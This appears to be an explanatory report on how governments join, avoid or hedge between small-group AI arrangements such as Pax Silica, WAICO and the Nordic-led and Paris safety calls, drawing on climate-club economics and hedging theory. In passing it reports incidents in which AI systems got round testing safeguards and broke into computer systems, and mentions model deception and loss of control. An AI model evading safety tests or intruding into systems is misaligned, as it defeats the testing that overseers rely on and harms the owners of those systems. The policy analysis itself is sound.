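# How States Respond to Small-Group Arrangements on Frontier AI Safety

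## What is a small-group arrangement on frontier AI safety, and how can a state respond to one?

In a small-group arrangement on frontier AI safety, a limited number of governments agree to test, limit or oversee the most capable AI models without waiting for the rest of the world. Every other government must then decide whether to join, stay out or back a rival. Between late June and late September 2026, Kazakhstan signed on to three AI initiatives, each with different sponsors. It signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, and three weeks later became a founding member of the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Assel Bitabar recounts in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026). In September its president signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*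 (2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched. Other governments were offered the same three documents and signed two, one or none of them.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so an arrangement on frontier AI covers different models and companies as the technology advances. The concerns about these models have changed too. In May 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), ministers at a summit in Seoul agreed that such models could pose severe risks if they helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. By September 2026, the signers of the Nordic-led call were pointing to incidents in which AI systems had already got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

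A minilateral arrangement is cooperation among a small, selected group of states rather than one open to all. It may be a treaty, a network or a joint statement. In practice, the word covers groups that are small for different reasons. Pax Silica is selective on purpose. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes cooperation among "like-minded countries" in its account of the initiative's second summit. The Nordic-led call is open to the leader of any country and is small only because few have signed.

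A middle power is a state with real diplomatic, economic or technical weight that cannot set the terms alone. A small state has little weight and mostly takes the terms that others set. Scholars dispute both labels. Some identify middle powers by ranking states on output, population or military spending, but disagree about where to draw the lines. Others define middle powers by conduct, as the states that mediate and build coalitions. This second definition is a poor basis for explaining why states join small groups, because it makes "middle powers join coalitions" true by definition. Some definitions of a small state use population, with the Commonwealth drawing its line at about 1.5 million and the Forum of Small States at the United Nations at about ten million. Others treat smallness as relative, so that a state may be weak beside one neighbour and strong beside another.

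AI makes it even harder to sort states by power. Singapore has about six million people, yet it runs an AI safety institute whose work OpenAI, a leading AI company, highlighted in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* (2026). Kazakhstan is far larger and has minerals that the AI industry wants, but Bitabar observes that it does not produce the core technology it is trying to acquire. For this subject, the most workable approach is to set apart the United States and China, which have the most power over the terms of these arrangements, and to count any other state with some kind of influence as a middle power. That includes Britain and France, which many scholars would rank as great powers because of their nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

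### Why governments try small groups, and what outsiders object to

Few countries host the companies that build frontier models. The Swiss outlet cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (2026) describes the United States and China as the technologically leading powers. If the governments of the few host countries adopted a testing rule, it would cover most frontier models. Adding another 150 countries would make the rule more legitimate but bring in hardly any more developers.

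Talks among all states are also slow. Governments negotiated the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, for nearly two decades before it took effect in January 2026. Even then, as The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* (2026) explains, they still had to set up its secretariat and scientific body. On that timetable, negotiators who began work on frontier AI today would finish in the 2040s. This delay is as much a reason for a government to act alone as it is to form a small group. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organisation, responded to the Nordic-led call by telling cash.ch that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the American government to enforce the laws they already have, with heavy fines or prison for executives.

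A small group also has to include the right members, and the record on this is poor. The United States, China, Britain and France were all missing from the Nordic-led call when it appeared (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The French organisers of the later Paris Call for AI Safety, in November 2026, partly worked around this gap by signing up developers directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral all signed (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

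Outsiders object that they have no say in rules that will affect them. If a few governments decide how developers must test a model before release, their decision affects users everywhere. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, made the objection in economic terms in Shanghai in July 2026, saying, "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." A declaration published by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, rejects the picture of AI as "a race between a handful of countries or companies" and calls for a more inclusive global dialogue.

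China makes a sharper version of the complaint. Asked about a new Pax Silica agreement in November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department had said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country. Mao was objecting to a group concerned with supply chains, and her objection does not automatically apply to one concerned with testing models. The Nordic organisers seem to have anticipated the problem. Their text includes a demand that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and its signers warn against widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. This addresses how the benefits are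 shared, but only partly addresses who writes the rules.

### Three types of arrangement

This section distinguishes three types of international AI agreement, because a government can sign one without taking any position on the others. News reports often treat them all as steps towards, or away from, "AI governance".

The stated purpose of safety arrangements is to test, limit or oversee dangerous AI capabilities. The first was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the risks of frontier AI together. Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* (2023) lists this as the first item on their agenda. The Nordic-led call and the Paris Call are also safety arrangements. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that signers of the Paris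 Call committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the systems.

Supply-chain groupings deal with the chips, minerals, energy and investment that AI needs. They may carry security conditions, but they do not govern model safety. The main example is Pax Silica, whose vocabulary makes it easy to mistake for a safety arrangement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that its founding declaration uses the words "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. In November 2026 ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which uses the American government's new name for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. The working groups they proposed include one on "SI security and resilience", according to the State Department text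 in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

Security in that text mostly means keeping thieves, smugglers and hostile states away from technology, ports and networks, which is a different question from whether a particular model is safe to release. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has been open about this difference. Helberg told the June 2026 summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* (2026).

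General AI cooperation bodies have broader and vaguer purposes, including development, training, shared standards and a voice for countries without an AI industry. WAICO is the most ambitious. Safety is one of several aims for its founders, who want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Regional organisations do similar work on a smaller scale. In May 2026 the leaders of the Eurasian Economic Union, which includes Russia and Kazakhstan, adopted a declaration on responsible AI. Fakti.bg's *Responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the declaration as largely about exchanging experience and building technological partnerships.

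Some broad statements belong to this type even though no organisation backs them. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* (2025) reported that the first 61 signatories at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 endorsed "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, supported sustainability and warned against market concentration.

A rough way to tell the types apart is to ask what would count as a breach. A developer's home government would breach a safety arrangement by allowing a dangerous model to be released untested. A member of a supply-chain grouping would breach its agreement by letting restricted chips reach a rival. For a general cooperation body, it is often hard to think of anything that would count as a breach.

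### What a signature means

A signature can create a legal duty. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the WAICO agreement a treaty, and the founders intend to create an independent international organisation. Signing a treaty is usually only the first step, since most treaties bind a state fully only once it has ratified them, meaning it has confirmed its consent under its domestic procedures. The United States has signed but not ratified the High Seas Treaty, so it can attend meetings as an observer but cannot vote, and other states expect it to respect the treaty's objectives.

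Signing an arrangement can also give a state a seat in a technical network. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which links publicly backed AI safety institutes. According to a UK government press release, members share information about models, including their capabilities and risks, and monitor safety incidents. No treaty requires them to do this. A seat takes money and staff, because a state needs an institute to fill it, but it also provides knowledge that outsiders lack. For a government that wants to understand frontier models, it may well be worth more than membership of a formal organisation with no testing programme. The signers of the Paris Call plan to build on this network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation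 and Science.

A state's leader may also sign a statement on its behalf. The Nordic-led call carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, while Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times notes that its signers created no agency and set no technical thresholds. The Paris Call's commitments are more specific and include mechanisms for shutting models off, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the text lacks means of enforcement.

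The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to an arrangement's strength. WAICO's 29 founding members agreed to set up an organisation, while the leaders from 20 countries who joined the Nordic-led call only agreed with a page of text.

### The range of responses

A state has more options than joining or staying out, whether or not it is invited. They run roughly from most to least supportive.

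- Join fully: the state accepts all the commitments and takes part in the work that follows. Singapore's prime minister signed the Nordic-led call, and its safety institute helps to develop the evaluation tools that such a call requires.
- Join selectively: the state accepts some of the commitments or documents and leaves the rest. At the June 2026 Pax Silica summit 35 governments signed a statement favouring pro-growth AI rules, as Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reported, although Pax Silica's own declaration had only 25 signatories by October.
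- Take part without signing: the state attends, and perhaps contributes expertise, but keeps its name off the text. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the meeting that produced the Paris Call, and none of the three appears among the six states that the news agency dpa-AFX lists as signers in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026).
- Abstain: the state stays outside without opposing the arrangement or joining a rival. France did not sign the Nordic-led call at its launch, and seven weeks later it convened a safety initiative of its own with Finland and Norway among the signers, so hostility is an unlikely explanation.
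- Join rivals at once: the state becomes a member of competing arrangements, as Kazakhstan did with Pax Silica and WAICO.
- Counter: the state opposes the arrangement, or founds or joins a rival to it. At the Paris summit of 2025 the United States refused to sign the closing statement, and Vice-President J.D. Vance used a speech there to warn that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

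The order is only approximate. A state in two rival groups may be a full member of both, but it differs from other members because it has declined to choose between the groups. Scholars of international relations would call this hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either.

Motives are also hard to infer from a list of signatories. A state may be missing because it disagrees, because its ministry is slow or because it plans to sign soon. When the San Francisco Declaration appeared with ten signatories, Helberg already expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within days, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands had earlier attended the first Pax Silica summit, in December 2025, without joining its declaration, and signed it the following June.

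Countering is the response that observers are most likely to attribute to a state by mistake. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that China proposed WAICO at its annual AI conference in July 2025. The United States and its partners launched Pax Silica five months later. WAICO still looks like China's reply to Pax Silica, and some of its members may value it as one, but a government that joined for training or investment was not necessarily opposing anything.

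### Main arrangements, 2023 to 2026

| Arrangement | Date | Convenor | Type | Participants | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Britain | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety | 27 countries and the EU | No |
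| Paris AI Action Summit statement | Feb 2025 | France and India | General cooperation | 61 first signatories | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Dec 2025 | United States | Supply chain | 25 by Oct 2026 | No |
| Eurasian Economic Union declaration on AI | May 2026 | Eurasian Economic Union | General cooperation | 5 member states | No |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | United States | Supply chain | 35 | No |
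| WAICO founding agreement | July 2026 | China | General cooperation | 29 countries | Yes, as a treaty once in force |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Sept 2026 | Finland and Norway | Safety | 20 countries and the European Commission | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety | Nov 2026 | France | Safety | 6 countries, plus companies and civil society groups | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | United States | Supply chain | 10 countries | No |

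## When does it pay a state to join a small group?

A state gains by joining when it is better off inside the group than outside it. Outsiders benefit from the group's work too, which makes the comparison harder. If a few governments stop their companies from releasing a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments did nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A state that enjoys it without contributing is a free-rider.

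Most of the theory comes from economists who studied climate treaties. Climate change is a similar problem, since each country pays to cut its own emissions and the whole world shares the benefit. In the simplest model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), a country acting only in its own interest sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions, multiplied by its share of the world economy. Ten equal countries would each set a tenth of the price that would be best for all ten. With the real sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12 per cent of the best one.

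A government can solve this kind of problem at home with taxes or regulation, but nobody has that authority over sovereign states. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements states would keep out of self-interest. In one of his models, the number of signatories, the terms and the conduct of non-signatories all depend on one another. In the other, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, but only in ways they would not later want to renegotiate. In both models, such self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

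A group of this kind is stable only if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) describes these two conditions as standard in the field.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, ten equal states can each take a safety precaution, such as testing AI models before release. A state that takes the precaution loses 1 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A state acting alone would lose 1 to get 0.3, so none acts. If all ten acted, each would receive 3 and lose 1, for a net gain of 2.

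Suppose some of them form a group. With three members, each gets 0.9 − 1, a loss of 0.1, so the group is not worth having. With four, each gets 1.2 − 1, a gain of 0.2, while the six outsiders each get the full 1.2 because they contribute nothing. The group then stays at four. If a member left, the other three would be making a loss and would stop, so the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 − 1, or 0.5, which is less than the 1.2 it gets outside.

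The ten states together gain 8 from this group, compared with 20 if they all took part. Outsiders gain six times as much as members, so every government has a reason to wait for four others to join first. Nordhaus found even smaller stable groups in a version where members raise their efforts as the group grows. Those groups have two or three members, however many countries exist, and ten equal countries would split into five pairs.

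The group could also offer a club benefit worth *p* that only members receive, such as early access to advanced models or a share in test results. An outsider that joins gives up 1, gets back 0.3 from its own precaution and receives *p*, so it joins only if *p* exceeds 0.7. This threshold is the same for the fifth state as for the tenth, so a reward slightly above 0.7 would bring in all ten. But somebody has to provide the reward, and Falkner (2015) points out in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* that the size of a club affects how much countries will pay for its benefits.

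A rival group raises the price. If it offers the state a benefit *r* on condition that the state stays out of the safety group, *p* must exceed 0.7 + *r*. Let *p* be 0.8 and *r* be 0.4, and consider a state that could become the fifth member of the safety group:

| Choice | What the state gets |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 1.2 |
| Safety group only | 1.3 |
| Rival group only | 1.6 |
| Both groups | 1.7 |

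A state that can join both the safety group and its rival does so. If it has to choose, it picks the rival, and the safety group loses a willing member. This happens whichever group demands exclusivity. If the safety group makes the demand, it has to raise its reward from 0.8 to more than 1.1 to win the state back. Any government that asks partners to choose between AI groupings, as American officials have done, risks losing members this way.

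### Climate clubs and the trouble with penalties

Nordhaus concluded that voluntary climate agreements would keep failing without penalties for non-members. In his proposed club, members commit to a minimum carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a charge on each product's carbon content because that would not reach most emissions. The United States, for example, exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a charge would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

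To test the idea, he built a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining raises its income. He ran it with four carbon prices and with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. For each combination, he looked for a coalition that no set of regions would want to change.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
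| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4, with members coming and going |

In one of his examples, all the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year compared with staying out. A 4 per cent tariff turns this into a gain of $44.1 billion, partly because the United States would collect tariffs from the countries still outside.

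At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, the club breaks up because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not. Similarly, if the precaution in the worked example cost 1.5 instead of 1, the reward would have to exceed 1.2 instead of 0.7. Governments that want a demanding safety arrangement therefore need much stronger inducements than those that want a declaration of principles.

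Nordhaus's climate club is vulnerable to retaliation, which he assumed countries would amend trade law to forbid. Hagen and Schneider dropped this assumption and found that tariffs on outsiders hold a club together only above a threshold size. In a smaller club, retaliation harms the members more than their own tariffs help them, and membership becomes less attractive than if the club had never used tariffs. Having no club is then always a stable outcome. In a summary of the published version of the study, Hagen and Schneider add that sanctions can succeed only if both Europe and the United States belong. They advise small clubs against sanctions in their 2022 paper, which Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin lists as *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*.

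Experience supports them. Falkner notes that the United States, China and India all challenged the European Union's plan to make foreign airlines join its carbon market. Nordhaus presented his results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warned of the danger to world trade.

A trade threat did work in one environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the treaty bans trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Members never had to carry out the threat. But conditions were unusually good. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Rich countries had also paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 towards poor countries' compliance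 costs. A frontier AI developer ordered to delay a model has no obvious replacement product to sell, and its home government has less reason to welcome the rule.

### Efficiency against legitimacy

Incentives are only part of the case for small groups. In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, the journalist Moisés Naím argued that talks among nearly 200 countries had stopped producing results. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on each problem. He put this "magic number" at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. The political economist Miles Kahler had coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and Naím popularised it.

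For frontier AI, a small group may need as few as two members, the United States and China. Neither had signed the Nordic-led call at its launch, so it lacked the members that justify a small group in Naím's argument, yet it was still small enough to annoy those left out.

Falkner agrees that small groups bargain more easily, since negotiators have fewer interests to reconcile and can talk in private, but he doubts that this is enough. At the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, two weeks of talks among all states failed to produce an agreement. A handful of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then produced an accord by avoiding the hardest question, how to divide the cuts in emissions. The trade club founded after the Second World War did much better, growing from 23 members to 161 by April 2015, but its members were sharing out gains, while climate negotiators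 were mostly sharing out costs. If a government does not want to restrain its own AI companies, negotiating in a smaller group will not change its mind.

Critics also object to the exclusion itself. Eckersley (2012), in *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, contrasts inclusive multilateralism with "exclusive minilateralism", in which only the major emitters negotiate. In Fair Observer's summary of her view, exclusive deals may break a deadlock but often lack legitimacy. Naím expected this complaint and answered that the group should admit any country "willing to play by the rules agreed upon by the original group". Latecomers would still have no part in writing those rules, which is what they were objecting to. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), an early response on an international law blog, criticised Naím and those debating him for all but ignoring questions of norms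 and legality.

Falkner offers a more useful reply by separating two kinds of legitimacy. A process can earn legitimacy by being fair and inclusive or by getting results, and talks among all states were losing the kind that comes from results. He considers whether a club could restore it while keeping formal ties to the wider system, so that weaker states are still represented. One variant he reviews would seat the most vulnerable countries beside the most powerful. An AI safety arrangement could copy this by giving places to states that have no developers but would suffer badly from harms such as an AI-assisted attack on their hospitals or banks.

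This dispute affects the decision to join. A government that had no part in writing the rules has to defend them at home as somebody else's, which makes membership less attractive than joining a rival group that is open to new members. Barrett gives an example of how strongly governments can feel about this. When Britain held a debate on climate change in the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that the subject had left the General Assembly, where each has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution or even a statement. Efficiency is a good reason to start with few states, but the founders will find it harder to add members later if they have already settled everything.

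### What kind of public good is AI safety?

In the worked example, each precaution adds the same amount to everybody's safety. Economists call this a summation good, because the total effort determines the result. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example. For a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts. If one country can deflect an asteroid, nobody else needs to try. For a weakest-link good, the smallest effort determines the result. If one landowner neglects a stretch of an island's sea wall, the whole island floods.

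Research on safety methods is close to a best-shot public good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every developer can use it. A state with few resources can leave such work to others and lose little except influence over what the researchers study.

Preventing the release of a dangerous model looks more like a weakest-link good. Careful testing by nine developers does not help much if the tenth releases a model that can design a pathogen. Suppose that each of the ten states in the example gets 3 if all ten take the precaution and nothing if even one does not. When the other nine comply, the tenth gains a net 2 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to free-ride. But a state that expects another to refuse will refuse too. Universal compliance and universal refusal are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on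 whether governments trust each other to comply.

A state with a private reason to refuse can break this arrangement. If the tenth state would earn 4 by hosting a careless developer but only 2 by complying, the others would have to pay it more than 2 to comply. They could easily afford this, since the nine of them gain 18 between them. But such payments could encourage other states to create problems that they can then be paid to stop. Barrett cites a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, that paid factories to destroy a potent greenhouse gas produced as a by-product of making refrigerants. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerants, which gave them a reason to expand production.

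Frontier AI combines these types. Few countries host frontier developers today, so safety depends on only a few states. That number may grow, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, and strict rules in one country could push developers to a laxer one, much as carbon rules push factories abroad. For a state with cheap energy and no frontier developer of its own, joining a safety arrangement may therefore matter most as a promise not to become a refuge for developers avoiding stricter rules.

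Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model, but noted that they would change the problem. If disaster follows only when total emissions pass some limit, many different combinations of countries could keep emissions below it, and a coalition might survive the loss of one member but not of several. The same would be true of AI if societies could withstand one badly tested model but not a dozen, though nobody knows how many they could withstand.

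### Rewards and penalties in AI treaty designs

Several proposals for AI treaties include incentives of the kind that climate economists studied. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found three main types of incentive: a joint research laboratory, a share in the benefits of AI, and restrictions on trade with outsiders. They considered benefit sharing and trade restrictions the most promising.

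The best-known trade design is jurisdictional certification, which Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a new International AI Organisation would certify states, rather than companies, for complying with international standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Firms would also need a licence to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and computing providers could refuse service to unlicensed firms.

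Joining is attractive to a state with no frontier developer because it has almost nothing to regulate and keeps access to the certified market. Like the Montreal Protocol's, the trade rule covers the dangerous product itself rather than all imports, so it may be easier to defend than Nordhaus's tariff.

The bargain gets worse if only one of the two leading AI powers takes part. Certified states would then have to limit their AI trade with the other, so the rule would work as an exclusivity condition. A government that buys chips from one power and models from the other would have to choose between *p* and *r*, even if nobody intended to create rival blocs.

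Members also might not carry out the threat. Nordhaus chose tariffs because a modest tariff benefits the country that imposes it. Refusing to trade in advanced AI hurts both sides, and could hurt a small customer more than a large supplier. If the United States stayed uncertified, members that relied on American models would hurt themselves by refusing to trade. A proposed trade coalition of middle powers against superintelligence would face the same problem.

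Benefit sharing avoids this, because it rewards members without penalising outsiders. States far from the frontier could receive access to models, computing power or technical help. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that benefit sharing may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The benefits give states a reason to join only if outsiders can't get them, so open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce what a group can offer.

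Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own design, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could keep building models above a computing-power threshold only if auditors found the risk acceptable. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine the models during development, and accredited private firms could check security and management. If an institute judged a risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to ensure that work paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

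They would also not exempt an international research institute. Some other proposals reserve the most powerful models for a joint laboratory, which would give its members something no outsider could build. Without that privilege, a joint laboratory gives states less reason to join, although a state with few researchers might still value the training.

The treaty is well designed for finding risks but does less to keep its most important members committed. Each government would be responsible for pausing its own companies. Barrett identified the same weakness in the Kyoto Protocol, under which a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 in the next period. The country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to take part in that period.

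### Where the model fits AI badly

The worked example assumes ten equal states that agree about the danger and can see what the others are doing, and none of these assumptions holds for frontier AI.

States differ in what they can contribute and what they would have to give up. Suppose a state has no developers, so the precaution lowers its payoff by only 0.1 and adds nothing to anyone's safety. With *p* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.4, it gets 0.7 from the safety group and 0.4 from the rival, so it picks the safety group even if it can join only one. An exclusivity condition does the most harm among states with an AI industry to restrain, which are the ones a safety group most needs. A small state will still turn down the safety group if the rival supplies most of its investment or electricity, because *r* is then much larger than 0.4. Neither choice would be much evidence of what the government thinks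 of AI risk.

Governments also disagree about the danger. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts dispute how likely or near the worst outcomes are, and they expect people to act mainly after concrete harm has occurred. In the example, the benefit of 0.3 is each government's estimate of how much the precaution helps. If every government raised its estimate to 0.6, two states would be enough to make a group worthwhile, so the stable group would shrink from four to two. The reward needed to attract another member would also fall, from 0.7 to 0.4. A frightening incident may therefore produce a smaller founding group that is easier to enlarge, but it cannot bring in a government that draws a different conclusion from the same incident.

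The assumption that members can see who complies is the hardest to repair. Barrett recounts that when the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, everyone could see the breach, and the European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush withdrew the American tariffs before the European ones took effect. If a government let a developer skip a safety test, there would be no such public evidence. Even a completed test might prove little, since Britain's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

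Engineers are working on ways to check how AI chips are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a built-in processor that could prove how their owner had used them. Rival blocs might each supply part of the design, so that neither had to trust the other. Aarne and Petrie also calculate that inspectors who examined one finished chip in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. Other layers of inspection would improve the odds, but a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

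Poor detection makes membership more attractive but less useful, because a state can collect the club benefit, *p*, without taking the precaution. Suppose a state caught cheating loses this benefit. It then gains from complying only if *p* multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 0.7. If *p* is 0.8, the other members would have to catch more than seven cheats in eight. If they caught only half, *p* would have to exceed 1.4. The other members must also be able to withdraw the benefit. They can cut off continuing access to a partner's models, but they can't take back a data centre that the state already owns.

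## What does research on hedging say about states caught between rival blocs?

Unlike the government in the worked example, real governments seldom know what each group will give them. A ministry that builds its data centres around American chips cannot be sure that Washington will still allow their sale in five years, and one that relies on Chinese open-weight models cannot be sure that Chinese companies will keep releasing them. Hedging between the two powers, a term scholars borrowed from finance, is a way to insure against such losses.

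Hedging can lower a state's average gain while making a total loss less likely. Suppose a state gains 10 by relying on one power for all its AI, but only 8 by splitting its business between two, because it then has to maintain two sets of systems. Each power has a 20 per cent chance of cutting the state off, independently of the other. Relying on one power is worth 8 on average and leaves the state with nothing one time in five. Splitting is worth 6.4 on average and leaves it with nothing one time in 25. A government that could manage on half its supply, but not on none, might well accept the lower average.

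### Why balancing and bandwagoning did not fit Southeast Asia

Older theory gave a weaker state two main choices: balance against another power by building up strength or alliances, or bandwagon by siding with that power. Cheng-Chwee Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* distinguishes balancing against the strongest power, as Kenneth Waltz expected, from balancing against the most threatening one, as Stephen Walt expected. Denny Roy's *Southeast Asia and China* (2005) separates two meanings of bandwagoning: siding with a threatening country to avoid attack, and joining the winning side in the hope of economic gain. A government that joins a Chinese-led AI body for the training and investment could be bandwagoning in the economic sense without fearing China.

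Southeast Asian governments cooperated with both the United States and China. Singapore opened a naval base in 2001 that could berth American aircraft carriers, and it also became the largest foreign investor in China. Malaysia let American ships use its ports and repair yards. In 2015 it also held a military exercise with China in the Strait of Malacca, then the largest between China and any member of ASEAN, the region's main organisation.

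Southeast Asian governments wanted China's trade and hoped to draw it into regional rules, but they did not know how it would behave once it was stronger, so they helped to keep American forces nearby. Evelyn Goh and others had reached this explanation by the mid-2000s. It improved on the view, common among outsiders in the early 1990s, that these governments had no strategy (Goh, *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*, The Asan Forum, 2016). According to Roy, a hedging state prepares for a threat that may appear later, whereas a balancing state responds to one it already perceives.

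### What counts as hedging

In Goh's 2005 account, a hedging state cultivates a middle position to avoid choosing one power at the obvious expense of another. Evidence would include engaging strongly with China while supporting the American military presence. An alliance or a military build-up would not be enough. According to Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019), she wrote in 2006 that policies resembling containment count as hedging only if the state also engages and reassures the other side, or has substantially different aims. By 2016 she was also using a narrower definition, "triangular hedging", in which moving closer to one power usually means moving away from the other. Under this definition, treaty allies of either power cannot really be hedging.

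Kuik's *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?* (BiblioAsia, 2008) defines hedging as a purposeful act in which a state bets on several counteracting options. In Kuik's account, the state seeks returns by trading with the rising power, drawing it into institutions and deferring to it on selected matters. It also insures against risk by finding other trading partners, using diplomacy to stop any one power from dominating, and strengthening its armed forces.

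His later test has three parts. The state must actively signal that it takes no side, spread its economic and strategic ties widely, and adopt measures that offset one another. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) uses a closely related test and requires a state to meet every part of it. Non-alignment alone fails that test because a non-aligned state need not do anything to offset its risks.

Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), consider such definitions too broad. They exclude anything that involves no security trade-off for a state, so they don't count trade with China as evidence of hedging. They define hedging as sending signals that leave doubt about how far a state shares security interests with a great power. A state that turned down the benefits of an American alliance to keep its freedom of action would qualify. They expect states that have treaties with the United States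 or major territorial disputes with China to balance instead.

Haacke distinguishes risks from threats. States hedge to make a risk, something that may go wrong, less likely or less harmful. They balance against or bandwagon with a power they already regard as a threat. To tell these strategies apart, he looks at whether leaders describe a problem as a risk or a threat, whether military improvements go beyond surveillance and modest cooperation, and whether the state leaves its future alignment unclear. A state working hard to make one great power its main protector is probably balancing, even if it trades with the other.

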